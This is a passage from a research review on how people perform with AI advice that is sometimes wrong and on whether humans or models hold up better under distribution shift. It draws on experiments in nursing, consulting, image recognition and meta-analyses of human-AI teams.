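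In the art study, general resistance to advice hurt participants' performance when the AI was right. Those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse on the 19 cases where it was right (a rank correlation of −0.42). The correlation was stronger (−0.61) when resistance was measured by how little a participant's accuracy fell after wrong advice. A test that used only wrong advice would therefore have given the highest scores to many of the people who benefited least from good advice. The association was weaker in the dermatology study.

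The dermatology participants lost 7.1 points on each of five cases, or about 0.36 correct answers per person. They corrected a tenth of their first mistakes by adopting correct advice, so by a rough calculation, the advice was still worthwhile overall if their first answers were wrong on at least 19% of the other 19 cases. For art, the threshold is about 15%. Both figures assume that people didn't abandon correct first answers when the AI agreed with them.

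The trip-planning study shows why the first answer matters. It had six conditions, combining three levels of complexity with two kinds of uncertainty. After wrong advice, final accuracy ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across conditions, and complexity had a clear effect (p < 0.001). But first answers varied in much the same way, and after adjusting for them the effect of complexity was no longer significant (p = 0.119). The low scores mostly came from cases that people had already found hard. Without the first answers, complexity might have seemed to make people much more vulnerable to bad advice. Recording only final answers in an experiment on unfamiliar cases could likewise lead researchers to blame the AI for errors people would have made without it.

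An experiment on logical reasoning with 249 participants tested whether a tutorial would help. Among people who initially misjudged their performance, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean, because people picked for an unusually large error usually have a smaller one next time. Knowing how well you are doing overall doesn't tell you which recommendation is wrong, and final accuracy on cases with wrong advice hardly changed. The tutorial's estimated effect was −1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.9 to +6.0, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

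### Nursing students and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested a tool that predicts medical emergencies. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Depending on the condition, they also saw

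- no AI assistance;
- a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency care;
- AI annotations marking the relevant data;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account of the study, defines good performance as more concern for emergency patients and less for the others. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

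A decline can exceed 100% because the percentages are relative to how well people separated the two kinds of patient without help. Suppose unaided participants gave emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a difference of 3. A 60% improvement would widen the difference to 4.8. A 100% decline would reduce it to zero, and a 120% decline would make it −0.6, meaning people worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

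The AI struggled with some patients whom unaided participants assessed easily. In principle, these different strengths could have led to complementary performance. But when participants saw a misleading prediction for one of these patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Follow-up analyses suggest that this happened because participants couldn't reliably tell which predictions were wrong, not because they had become lazy or consciously handed over the decision.

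Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo attributes this to the display, which showed the prediction as a solid red bar that overwhelmed everything else. Shown alone, annotations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, as predictions did, but the effect was weaker. *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) reports on a randomised trial with junior medical students, in which misleading written explanations from an AI reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones, unlike the annotations, brought no significant improvement.

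At the midpoint of each range, the nursing participants gained about 60% from the best predictions and lost about 108% from the worst. If the AI made only these two kinds of prediction, more than about 64% would have to be the best kind for the gains to outweigh the losses. A hospital couldn't use that figure as it stands, because real predictions also fall between these extremes and missing an emergency is usually worse than worrying about a healthy patient.

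The sample was large but included only 12 licensed nurses, so the findings are better evidence about nursing students than about the experts AI Frontiers refers to. All the results are based on ten patients, and more would be needed to know how typical the worst predictions were.

The researchers call their approach Joint Activity Testing. They measure how people and AI perform together on a range of difficult cases and report the results separately for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance, because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

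### Consultants given a task that GPT-4 got wrong

Another way to obtain bad advice is to choose a task that the AI can't do. In 2023, researchers and the Boston Consulting Group designed a business case for this purpose and gave it to 373 of the firm's consultants. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026, first released as a working paper in 2023). The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. GPT-4 processed the obvious figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

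| | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and advice on prompting | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4, yet access to it made them less accurate. Advice on how to write prompts seems to have lowered their accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups was only weakly significant (p = 0.08). Graders who didn't know the right answer found recommendations written with AI more coherent, whether they were right or wrong, so a manager reading them would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

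The researchers chose the case because people could solve it and GPT-4 would probably fail, so access to GPT-4 was unlikely to help. The informative result is the size of the harm, 14 to 25 points, though it comes from a single case, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. On a separate set of 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better answers.

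Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, on the site One Useful Thing, that it was already difficult in 2023 to find a task the AI would fail. The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may be able to do any particular task that an earlier one could not. The business case is therefore evidence of what people do with a plausible wrong answer, but a poor guide to which tasks current models get wrong.

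Later experiments avoid that problem by controlling the chatbot's answers directly. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people to give a quick but wrong answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or a wrong one, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as confident-sounding. Participants could consult the chatbot if they wished, and did so on more than half of the questions.

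In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered about 46% of the questions correctly. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. People who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even after errors.

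A gain of 25 points from correct advice and a loss of 15 from incorrect advice give a break-even accuracy of 37.5%, almost the same as in the LSAT experiment. People barely distinguished good advice from bad, but a chatbot that was right only half the time would still have improved their results, because they did poorly without it. Bad advice could hurt the consultants much more, since 84.5% of them could solve their case alone.

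### Bad advice on ordinary cases and on unfamiliar ones

These experiments measure the effect of wrong advice while holding the difficulty of the case constant, which comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar cases usually can't do. That effect is one of the two numbers needed to calculate a break-even accuracy. It may be different under a natural distribution shift, because the shift may also change people's unaided accuracy. For example, someone who would have misjudged a young defendant without help does not become less accurate by following a wrong prediction.

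The AI's accuracy also fell less in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, by 13.4 points on the bail task compared with a sudden 60 points in chess. With the correction and rejection rates estimated above for chess, the smaller drop would lower the players' results by about 11 points instead of nearly 50. It would also be much harder to notice. In five puzzles, an AI that is 80% accurate makes one mistake on average, and one that is 67% accurate makes fewer than two. People who partly adapted to a sudden collapse might not adapt to a moderate decline at all.

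Errors under a natural shift may also follow a pattern that people could learn, as players did in the assembly-line game. The change in accuracy itself gave the chess players no comparable rule to learn. They could become more suspicious of every suggestion or judge each one on its merits.

People may not use a warning sign even when they can see it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* varied a visible cue while keeping the AI's accuracy constant. It asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree didn't change people's decisions. Ignoring the disagreement did no harm here, because the advice was equally accurate either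 way. With an unfamiliar case, a person would first have to work out whether its unusual features affect the AI.

Researchers could study the cue and the bad advice together by giving people familiar and unfamiliar cases with the same scripted mix of right and wrong advice. If people corrected more of the wrong advice on the unfamiliar cases, relative to their unaided accuracy on those cases, lower AI accuracy could not explain the difference.

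## Humans and models tested separately on shifted data

People who argue for testing human-AI teams on OOD inputs often assume that human performance drops less than model performance when the data change. This was true in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, but the participants were crowdworkers with little training. Vision researchers have tested the assumption more thoroughly by showing the same images to people and models, without either advising the other.

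### Re-collected photographs

ImageNetV2 is one of the rebuilt test sets that Groh describes. Its photographs were gathered in nearly the same way as those in the original ImageNet test set. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested whether people also do worse on it. Five of the paper's authors each labelled 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. They had to choose among 1,000 classes for each photograph, 118 of them dog breeds.

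The labellers practised on 3,000 other photographs from the original collection and none from ImageNetV2. They also wrote a 400-page guide to the classes, which they could consult during labelling along with 100 example photographs per class. The labelling took a median of 36 hours per person. Labellers D and E had never seen the test photographs, but A, B and C had seen them while preparing the answer key, so those three stayed away from the data for six months before they began training.

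About a fifth of the photographs have more than one valid label. For example, a picture of a desk may also contain a screen and a mug. The researchers therefore accepted any label they had judged valid.

| | Original | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
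| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

With 1,000 photographs in each set, the standard error of a drop is about 1.2 points for most of these rows. The people's drops are too small to distinguish from zero, while FixRes fell by about five standard errors. FixRes was trained on a billion Instagram photographs, so a much larger training set did not eliminate the drop.

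Researchers first reported that models lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2 under the usual scoring rule, which accepts one label per photograph. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial portion of this drop to ImageNetV2 having more photographs with several valid labels. Shankar and colleagues had already allowed for multiple valid labels, so their smaller drops of 5 to 8 points are the better estimate.

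Wrong labels can also make a model look worse than it is, especially when researchers select the images that models fail on. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) applied screens of this kind to ImageNetV2 and then tested 36 models that had not been used in the screening. These models scored 72% on the whole collection but 23% on the images that one screen selected. On the selected images with verified labels, they scored 45%, so nearly half of the apparent shortfall disappeared.

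Models have since caught up with humans on the original photographs. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), ViT-3B scored 97.8% on the same 1,000 images, just ahead of the best human labeller at 97.4%. The labeller was still slightly more accurate on objects, as opposed to animals and other organisms, by 99.0% to 98.1%. The comparison didn't include ImageNetV2, so it doesn't show whether the newer models are as accurate on that dataset.

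### Losing accuracy and losing the lead

A model can lose more accuracy than people and still be ahead of them. The ranking reverses only if

model's drop − human's drop > model's original lead.

FixRes began 3.6 points ahead of Human A but lost 5.1 points more than Human A did, so it ended 1.5 points behind. It also fell behind Human B. Human E was already ahead of FixRes on the original photographs, and the shift widened that lead from 1.8 points to 6.9. ResNet-50 had the largest drop in the table, but this changed no rankings because the model was already last. On the short biographies described earlier, the AI lost accuracy and people gained some, but the AI stayed ahead.

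On average, the five labellers went from 0.3 points behind FixRes to 5.0 points ahead. The models' larger drops show that they were more sensitive to the change than people were. Someone deciding whose answer to use on the new photographs needs to know who was more accurate on them, which depends as much on the original lead as on the drops.

### Distorted images

People don't seem to notice the difference between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but a heavily blurred photograph is hard for everyone, so it is a harder test of their robustness. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected 85,120 judgements from 90 people in a laboratory and tested 52 models on the same images. The 17 sets of images included sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. People chose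 among 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog and airplane.

Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted visual processing. The researchers limited viewing this way to make the comparison fair with networks that process an image in a single pass, and they acknowledge that people might do better with more time.

The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People were more robust on the other five, which contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs, and images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. More training data improved robustness more than a newer design did. Averaged over all 17 sets, AlexNet, an older network, scored 43.4% and ResNet-50 scored 55.9%. A vision transformer trained on 14 million images scored 73.3%, above the human average, and Noisy Student, trained on 300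 million, scored 82.9%.

Some distortions came in many strengths, from barely visible to unrecognisable, so there is no single drop to compare with the one on ImageNetV2. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the data by asking how hard each distortion was for people. Their difficulty score is

(human accuracy on distorted images − human accuracy on undistorted images) / spread of human accuracy on undistorted images,

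with accuracies first converted to log-odds. A person has no fixed training set, so Xu and colleagues used this score to define how far out of distribution an image is for people.

Human accuracy was significantly lower than on undistorted images in all but seven of the 65 conditions, and in 11 conditions it wasn't significantly better than guessing. But it varied less than the models' accuracy across types of distortion. Models were typically more accurate than people on the conditions that people found easy, while people often did better under heavy blur. Under heavy contrast reduction or the removal of coarse detail, people and models ranked largely as they had at milder levels.

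### Whether people and models fail on the same images

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on entirely different images. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide beyond what chance would produce. If a person is right on a share h of images and a model on a share a, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

e = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a).

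If the share observed is o, then

error consistency = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Error consistency is 1 if both fail on exactly the same images, 0 if their failures overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less. Suppose a person is right on 80% of images, a model is right on 70%, and both are right or both are wrong on 70%. Chance alone would make that last figure 62%, so their error consistency is (0.70 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.21. Error consistency equals the error correlation used earlier when the two accuracies are equal, and is somewhat closer to zero when they differ.

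In the 2021 experiment, CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, had the highest average error consistency with people, at only 0.28. ResNet-50 had 0.21, and Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had 0.17. More accurate models made more human-like errors on the five sets where people were more robust, but not on the 12 where models were more robust.

Models agreed much more with each other. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were trained on the same photographs, had an error consistency between 0.56 and 0.74 on five sets of images. When Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a copy trained on photographs repainted in artistic styles, error consistency was lower on every set and about 0.1 on two of them. They suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts.

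By the earlier formula for shared errors, if both team members are 70% accurate, a person whose error consistency with the model is 0.28 could correct it on up to 15% of all images. A second model with an error consistency of 0.65 could correct it on up to 7%.

Xu and colleagues found that people's errors resembled each other's much more than models' errors resembled people's, at every level of difficulty where the comparison made sense. Models that combine vision and language made the most human-like errors overall. On the hardest images, people were mostly guessing, so they no longer failed on the same ones.

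### Distortions that are new to the models

Large image collections from the web already contain many blurry and noisy images, so these distortions may no longer be OOD for recent models. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur even in LAION, a very large public collection of web images. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small stickers cut from other photographs. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new images are about 70 from LAION, compared with 40 for images from an older set of distortions.

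Nineteen university students saw 600 images each. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, then two seconds to choose one of 16 categories.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Digital glitches | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Light and dark squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Overlaid shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
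| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Average of all six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

The best person and the best model may differ from row to row. In the last row, a single network, EVA-G, scored 12 points higher than the average of the best individual human results on each distortion. Each student seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the best person in a row is the best of about six, and a larger group might have included someone better.

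The general-purpose chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 50.2%, higher than the average person but lower than the composite of the best people. Both models date from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable.

These models beat people despite losing much of their accuracy. One large vision transformer scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs and 57% on the distorted ones, which was still ten points above the average student. Li and colleagues then trained it on other photographs with the same six distortions, and its score rose to about 88%. So roughly 30 of the 42 points it had lost were due to the distortions being new to it. The students hadn't practiced on these distortions either, because their warm-up used different ones.

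The models probably didn't recognise the objects the way people do. On photographs almost entirely covered by stickers, some models seem to have relied on small visible bits of background. That works when the background is typical for the object, but it could mislead a model shown a cow on a beach. Error consistency with people was again low, at about 0.45 or less.

### Easy questions for current models

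*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions meant to be easy for people. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants with changed names, order or layout. Every model answered each question six times without tools.

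The researchers report how often a single answer is right and how often a model would give 16 right answers in a row, four to each of the four questions in a family. The five best models did as follows.

| Model | Single answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |

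Their average in the right-hand column is 85.8%. Small error rates add up over 16 answers, so a model that looks nearly perfect on a single try can still give at least one wrong answer in one family out of five.

Four people also answered each original question, once each, with no calculator or internet. They were right 90.8% of the time. The five best models scored higher on single answers, even though the selection of questions favoured people. For a question to enter the exam, at least one of a panel of earlier models had to get it wrong at least once, and at least three of the four people had to get it right.

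The people's 90.8% and the models' 85.8% are not comparable, because the people were not asked the same question four times or shown the variants. If someone had a 90.8% chance of getting each question right, made unrelated mistakes on the four questions in a family, and always gave the same answer when a question was repeated, they would pass only 68% of the families. A real person's mistakes might be more closely related, which would raise the figure, but people would probably also find it hard to be right 16 times in a row.

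People and models had difficulty with different types of question. Their accuracies across 19 types had a rank correlation of −0.64, although the two groups' figures came from partly different questions. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. People also made careless mistakes, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. Models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in images, and visual perception errors made up 73% of their wrong answers. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 90.2% of the families about vision.

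More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low lowered its score for 16 right answers by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3.1 points on vision.

Questions qualified for the exam only if a model's answer was marked wrong, so some with incorrect answer keys could have been included, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* describes. Kelly and colleagues audited the questions that people had found easy and threw out 115 of the 251 families, for reasons that included ambiguity and incorrect keys. A model then reviewed the remaining wrong answers and flagged only 3% of them as possibly right.

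The exam is only indirect evidence about distribution shift, because the models' training data are secret and the questions may resemble some of that data. The clearest sign of a shift is that in 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given. Small changes to a question could also make many models fail. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and they rarely failed on the other three.

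### Which people and which shift

People no longer have a general advantage over models at recognizing everyday objects in shifted data. By 2021, the best models beat people on most of the common distortions, and by 2025 they beat them on average on distortions designed to be new. By late 2026, the leading chatbots also gave more correct answers than unaided people to simple questions chosen because earlier models had failed them. People kept an advantage on sketches, silhouettes and blur in the 2021 experiment, and a small one on mosaics in 2025, though newer models may have removed it.

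The result also depends on which people are tested. On the original ImageNet photographs, FixRes did better than Humans A and B but worse than C, D and E, so an experiment with only one of these people could have favoured either the model or the human. The best-known human score on ImageNet, from 2015, came from a single labeller who had trained on 500 images. All five trained labellers in 2020 were several points more accurate than the models from around 2015, which some researchers had already called superhuman.

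Accuracy also depends on what a person knows. Of the ten photographs that all five labellers got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. On the 590 object classes, every labeller was more accurate than FixRes on both the original photographs and ImageNetV2. A dog-show judge would presumably have done better on the dog breeds, and a crowdworker without months of preparation would have done worse on nearly everything. Shankar and colleagues leave open whether less practised people's accuracy would be as stable as the labellers' when the photographs changed.

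Time affects the human score too. People had a fifth of a second per image in one experiment, 2.5 seconds in another, and as long as they liked on ImageNet, where they took a median of 26 seconds. The ImageNet labellers spent longer on photographs they found difficult, and were almost always right on the ones they labelled quickly. People given a very short viewing time can't look longer at difficult images, so their score probably understates how well they would do at work.

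The type of shift matters just as much. Re-collecting photographs affected models but not people. Distortion removes information from the image, so both get worse, and which is more accurate depends on the information that remains. A new population can change which facts predict the outcome. Crowdworkers had no special knowledge of defendants under 25, and they were about as accurate as a model trained without data on any.

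An expert might do much better than a model on a new population, because the population may be new only to the model. A radiologist who has worked at a hospital for ten years knows its patients and scanners, even if the software was developed elsewhere. The reverse could easily be true for a rare disease, because the radiologist may have seen two cases in a career, while a model trained on records from many hospitals has seen hundreds. The experiments above can't settle either question, because their participants were students, raters and machine-learning researchers, and they mostly judged everyday objects and simple puzzles.

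## Whether a smaller human-AI gap goes with better teams

A distribution shift can bring a model's accuracy closer to people's, as it did in all three tasks of the experiment by Liu and colleagues. One influential hypothesis is that this should help teams, at least in comparison with the AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which reported the LSAT experiment described earlier, argues that a team is most likely to beat both its members when the human and the AI are about equally accurate.

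### Why similar accuracy should help

Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI alone outperformed the team in each of eight earlier studies of AI explanations. In one of them, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and the teams 74.6%. If human and AI errors were independent, people would be right and the AI wrong on about 7% of the reviews, and the AI would be right and people wrong on about 43%. The AI would therefore be right in about six out of seven disagreements, and to improve on its score, people would have to recognize the cases where they were right instead.

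Let B again be the share of cases where only the human is right, and C the share where only the AI is right. A team that always picked the right answer when either member had it would beat the better member by the smaller of B and C. For a given total of B and C, this gain is largest when the two are equal, which is when the human-AI gap is zero. Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that unequal partners can still complement each other if their errors differ enough, but expected this to be harder to observe.

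They therefore chose test items so that the AI would be about as accurate as people had been in pilot studies. Each crowdworker classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 LSAT questions. These are the results as reanalysed in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Human-AI gap | Team minus the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
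| Book reviews | 87.7 | 84.0 | 91.2 | +3.7 | +3.5 |
| Beer reviews | 81.5 | 84.0 | 88.9 | −2.5 | +4.9 |
| LSAT | 58.2 | 65.0 | 69.3 | −6.8 | +4.3 |

Teams showed complementary performance on all three tasks, though the LSAT result may be due to the particular questions used. When the reanalysis treats the items as a sample from a larger pool, the 95% intervals for the team's advantage are 1.0 to 6.6 points for books and 1.0 to 7.2 for beer, but −2.1 to 9.9 for the LSAT.

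The experiment shows that teams can succeed when the gap is small, but it had no condition with a large gap for comparison. It also differed from many earlier studies in two other ways, either of which could have helped the teams. Participants learned whether they were right after every item, and they earned a bonus for high scores, which they could not reach on the review tasks by copying the AI.

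### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different measures of performance, so the review converts each result to Hedges' g:

g = (team's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation across participants,

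with a small correction for studies with few people. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the team scores 5 points below the baseline, g is about −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The table gives the average effects with 95% confidence intervals.

| Results | Number | Team against the better of the two | Team against human alone | Team against AI alone |
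|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |

The first two comparisons in the bottom row have the same baseline, so their effects should be identical. They differ because the statistical model also uses the other 249 results. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the 121 results separately, both effects were 0.39 (0.20 to 0.58).

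On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams did better than both where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI where it was better. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because the review found signs that studies showing a gain were more likely to be published.

This split uses only the direction of the gap, so it doesn't directly test the comparable-accuracy hypothesis. A study in which people lead by one point counts the same as one in which they lead by 30. If near-equality mattered most, teams should also do well when the AI is slightly ahead and badly when people are far ahead, but the split can't show either pattern.

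If the pattern did apply to a shift that made the AI worse than people, the team's effect relative to the AI alone would rise from −0.53 to 2.20, while its effect relative to people alone would fall from 0.74 to 0.40. The accuracy gain and the value of assistance would move in opposite directions, as in the earlier worked example.

*AutoAnalysis*, a larger review of generative AI in which AI agents find the studies and extract the data, casts some doubt on the bottom row. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) and fell short of the better of the two (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). But they clearly outperformed people alone only where the AI was stronger than the people. Where people were stronger, people alone were the better of the two, so the review doesn't clearly confirm that teams succeed there. These subgroup analyses were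 exploratory, and few experiments with generative AI measure how the AI performs alone.

### From differences between studies to a shift

The number of OOD studies among the 106 experiments is unknown. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded details such as the type of task, data, AI and participant, but not whether the test cases came from the model's training distribution. Someone would have to go back through all 74 papers to find out.

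Even a perfect count would leave a harder problem, because people can be better than an AI for different reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People alone scored 55% on fake hotel reviews, and teams scored 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81% and teams 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

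If that is right, a shift may not produce the same benefit. People would become more accurate than the AI if its accuracy on hotel reviews dropped from 73% to 50%, but they would be no better than before at recognising a fake review or telling which of the AI's answers were wrong. The bird experts, by contrast, beat the AI because they knew about birds. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people and the AI were within two points of each other on the younger defendants, yet no group significantly beat the AI.

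Studies also differ in whether they gave participants feedback by telling them the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back through the 74 papers and found that only ten studies did. Compared with the better of human and AI, the average effect was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The effect was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

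None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain this. Still, immediate feedback could also explain why the teams in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues succeeded, since they had it as well as similar human and AI accuracy. After a real shift, people may be about as accurate as the AI but not get immediate feedback, because outcomes often arrive late or never.

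### Changing the AI while keeping the task

An experiment that gives people different AIs for the same task comes closer to isolating the effect of a shift. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people sort noisy photographs into 16 categories. Each person classified 192 images, first alone and then with advice, and learned the right answer after each one. The advice came from one of three versions of the same image-recognition network:

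- Classifier A had no training on noisy images and was well below human accuracy.
- Classifier B had brief training on them and was about as accurate as people.
- Classifier C had much more training on them and was better than people.

The noisy images were out-of-distribution for classifier A and in-distribution for classifier C, though the paper doesn't describe them this way. People saw the same kind of images in every condition, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results, although they could for the younger defendants. The comparison is imperfect because classifier A also had no training on the 16-category version of the task.

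With all three classifiers, final answers were more accurate on average than first answers, so even the weak one seems to have helped. Half of the participants saw only the AI's top answer, and the other half saw its confidence in every category, shown as shades of green. Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with classifier C, lowered them by 23% with classifier A, and made no significant difference with classifier B.

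People also changed their first answers more often when they saw classifier A's confidence, and less often when they saw classifier C's. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that classifier A's confidence scores were misleading, since they matched its accuracy least well. Accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But a distribution shift often worsens both at once, so a confidence display that helped when a hospital tested it only on familiar scans could do harm on new ones.

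These tests compare ways of displaying advice, so they don't show whether teams were more likely to be more accurate than either the human or the classifier alone when the classifier's accuracy was close to the human's.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), the main dataset in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, described earlier, randomly assigned people to work with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B on the same pool of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time. People alone scored 15.5 points lower than GPT-4o and 16.5 points higher than Llama, so the two human-AI gaps are almost the same size in opposite directions.

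Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, compared with 16 for Llama, although the intervals overlap. Combined with the gaps, these estimates put the teams more than 30 points above Llama alone and less than 10 above GPT-4o alone, even though Llama, the weaker model, probably helped people less. Llama's teams also had the larger lead over their better member, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found and shows that the size of the gap alone doesn't determine how well a team does.

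How a human-AI team compares with the AI alone depends on how researchers question the AI. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely instead of requiring a single letter, GPT-4o was more accurate on the mathematics questions than the people using it. With free answers, GPT-4o and Llama were 25 points apart on average when working alone, but 5 to 9 points apart when people used them. Users sometimes left out information the model needed, which hurt GPT-4o. They also sometimes caught the model's mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

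### Changing the people while keeping the AI

The gap also varies between people who use the same AI. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied volunteers on Stall Catchers, a website where the public helps Alzheimer's researchers by judging whether blood vessels in videos of mouse brains are blocked. All participants had done the task before, but their skill varied widely. They judged videos alone and then with one of three simulated AIs, which were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes.

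Novices improved with advice but didn't reach the AI's accuracy. The most skilled participants could generally tell when to follow the AI, and usually kept or improved their accuracy. Results varied most among people about as accurate as the AI, with advice helping some and hurting others. Their similar accuracy gave them plenty of room to improve, but whether they did depended on which advice they accepted, whereas a novice can benefit just by following a better AI more often.

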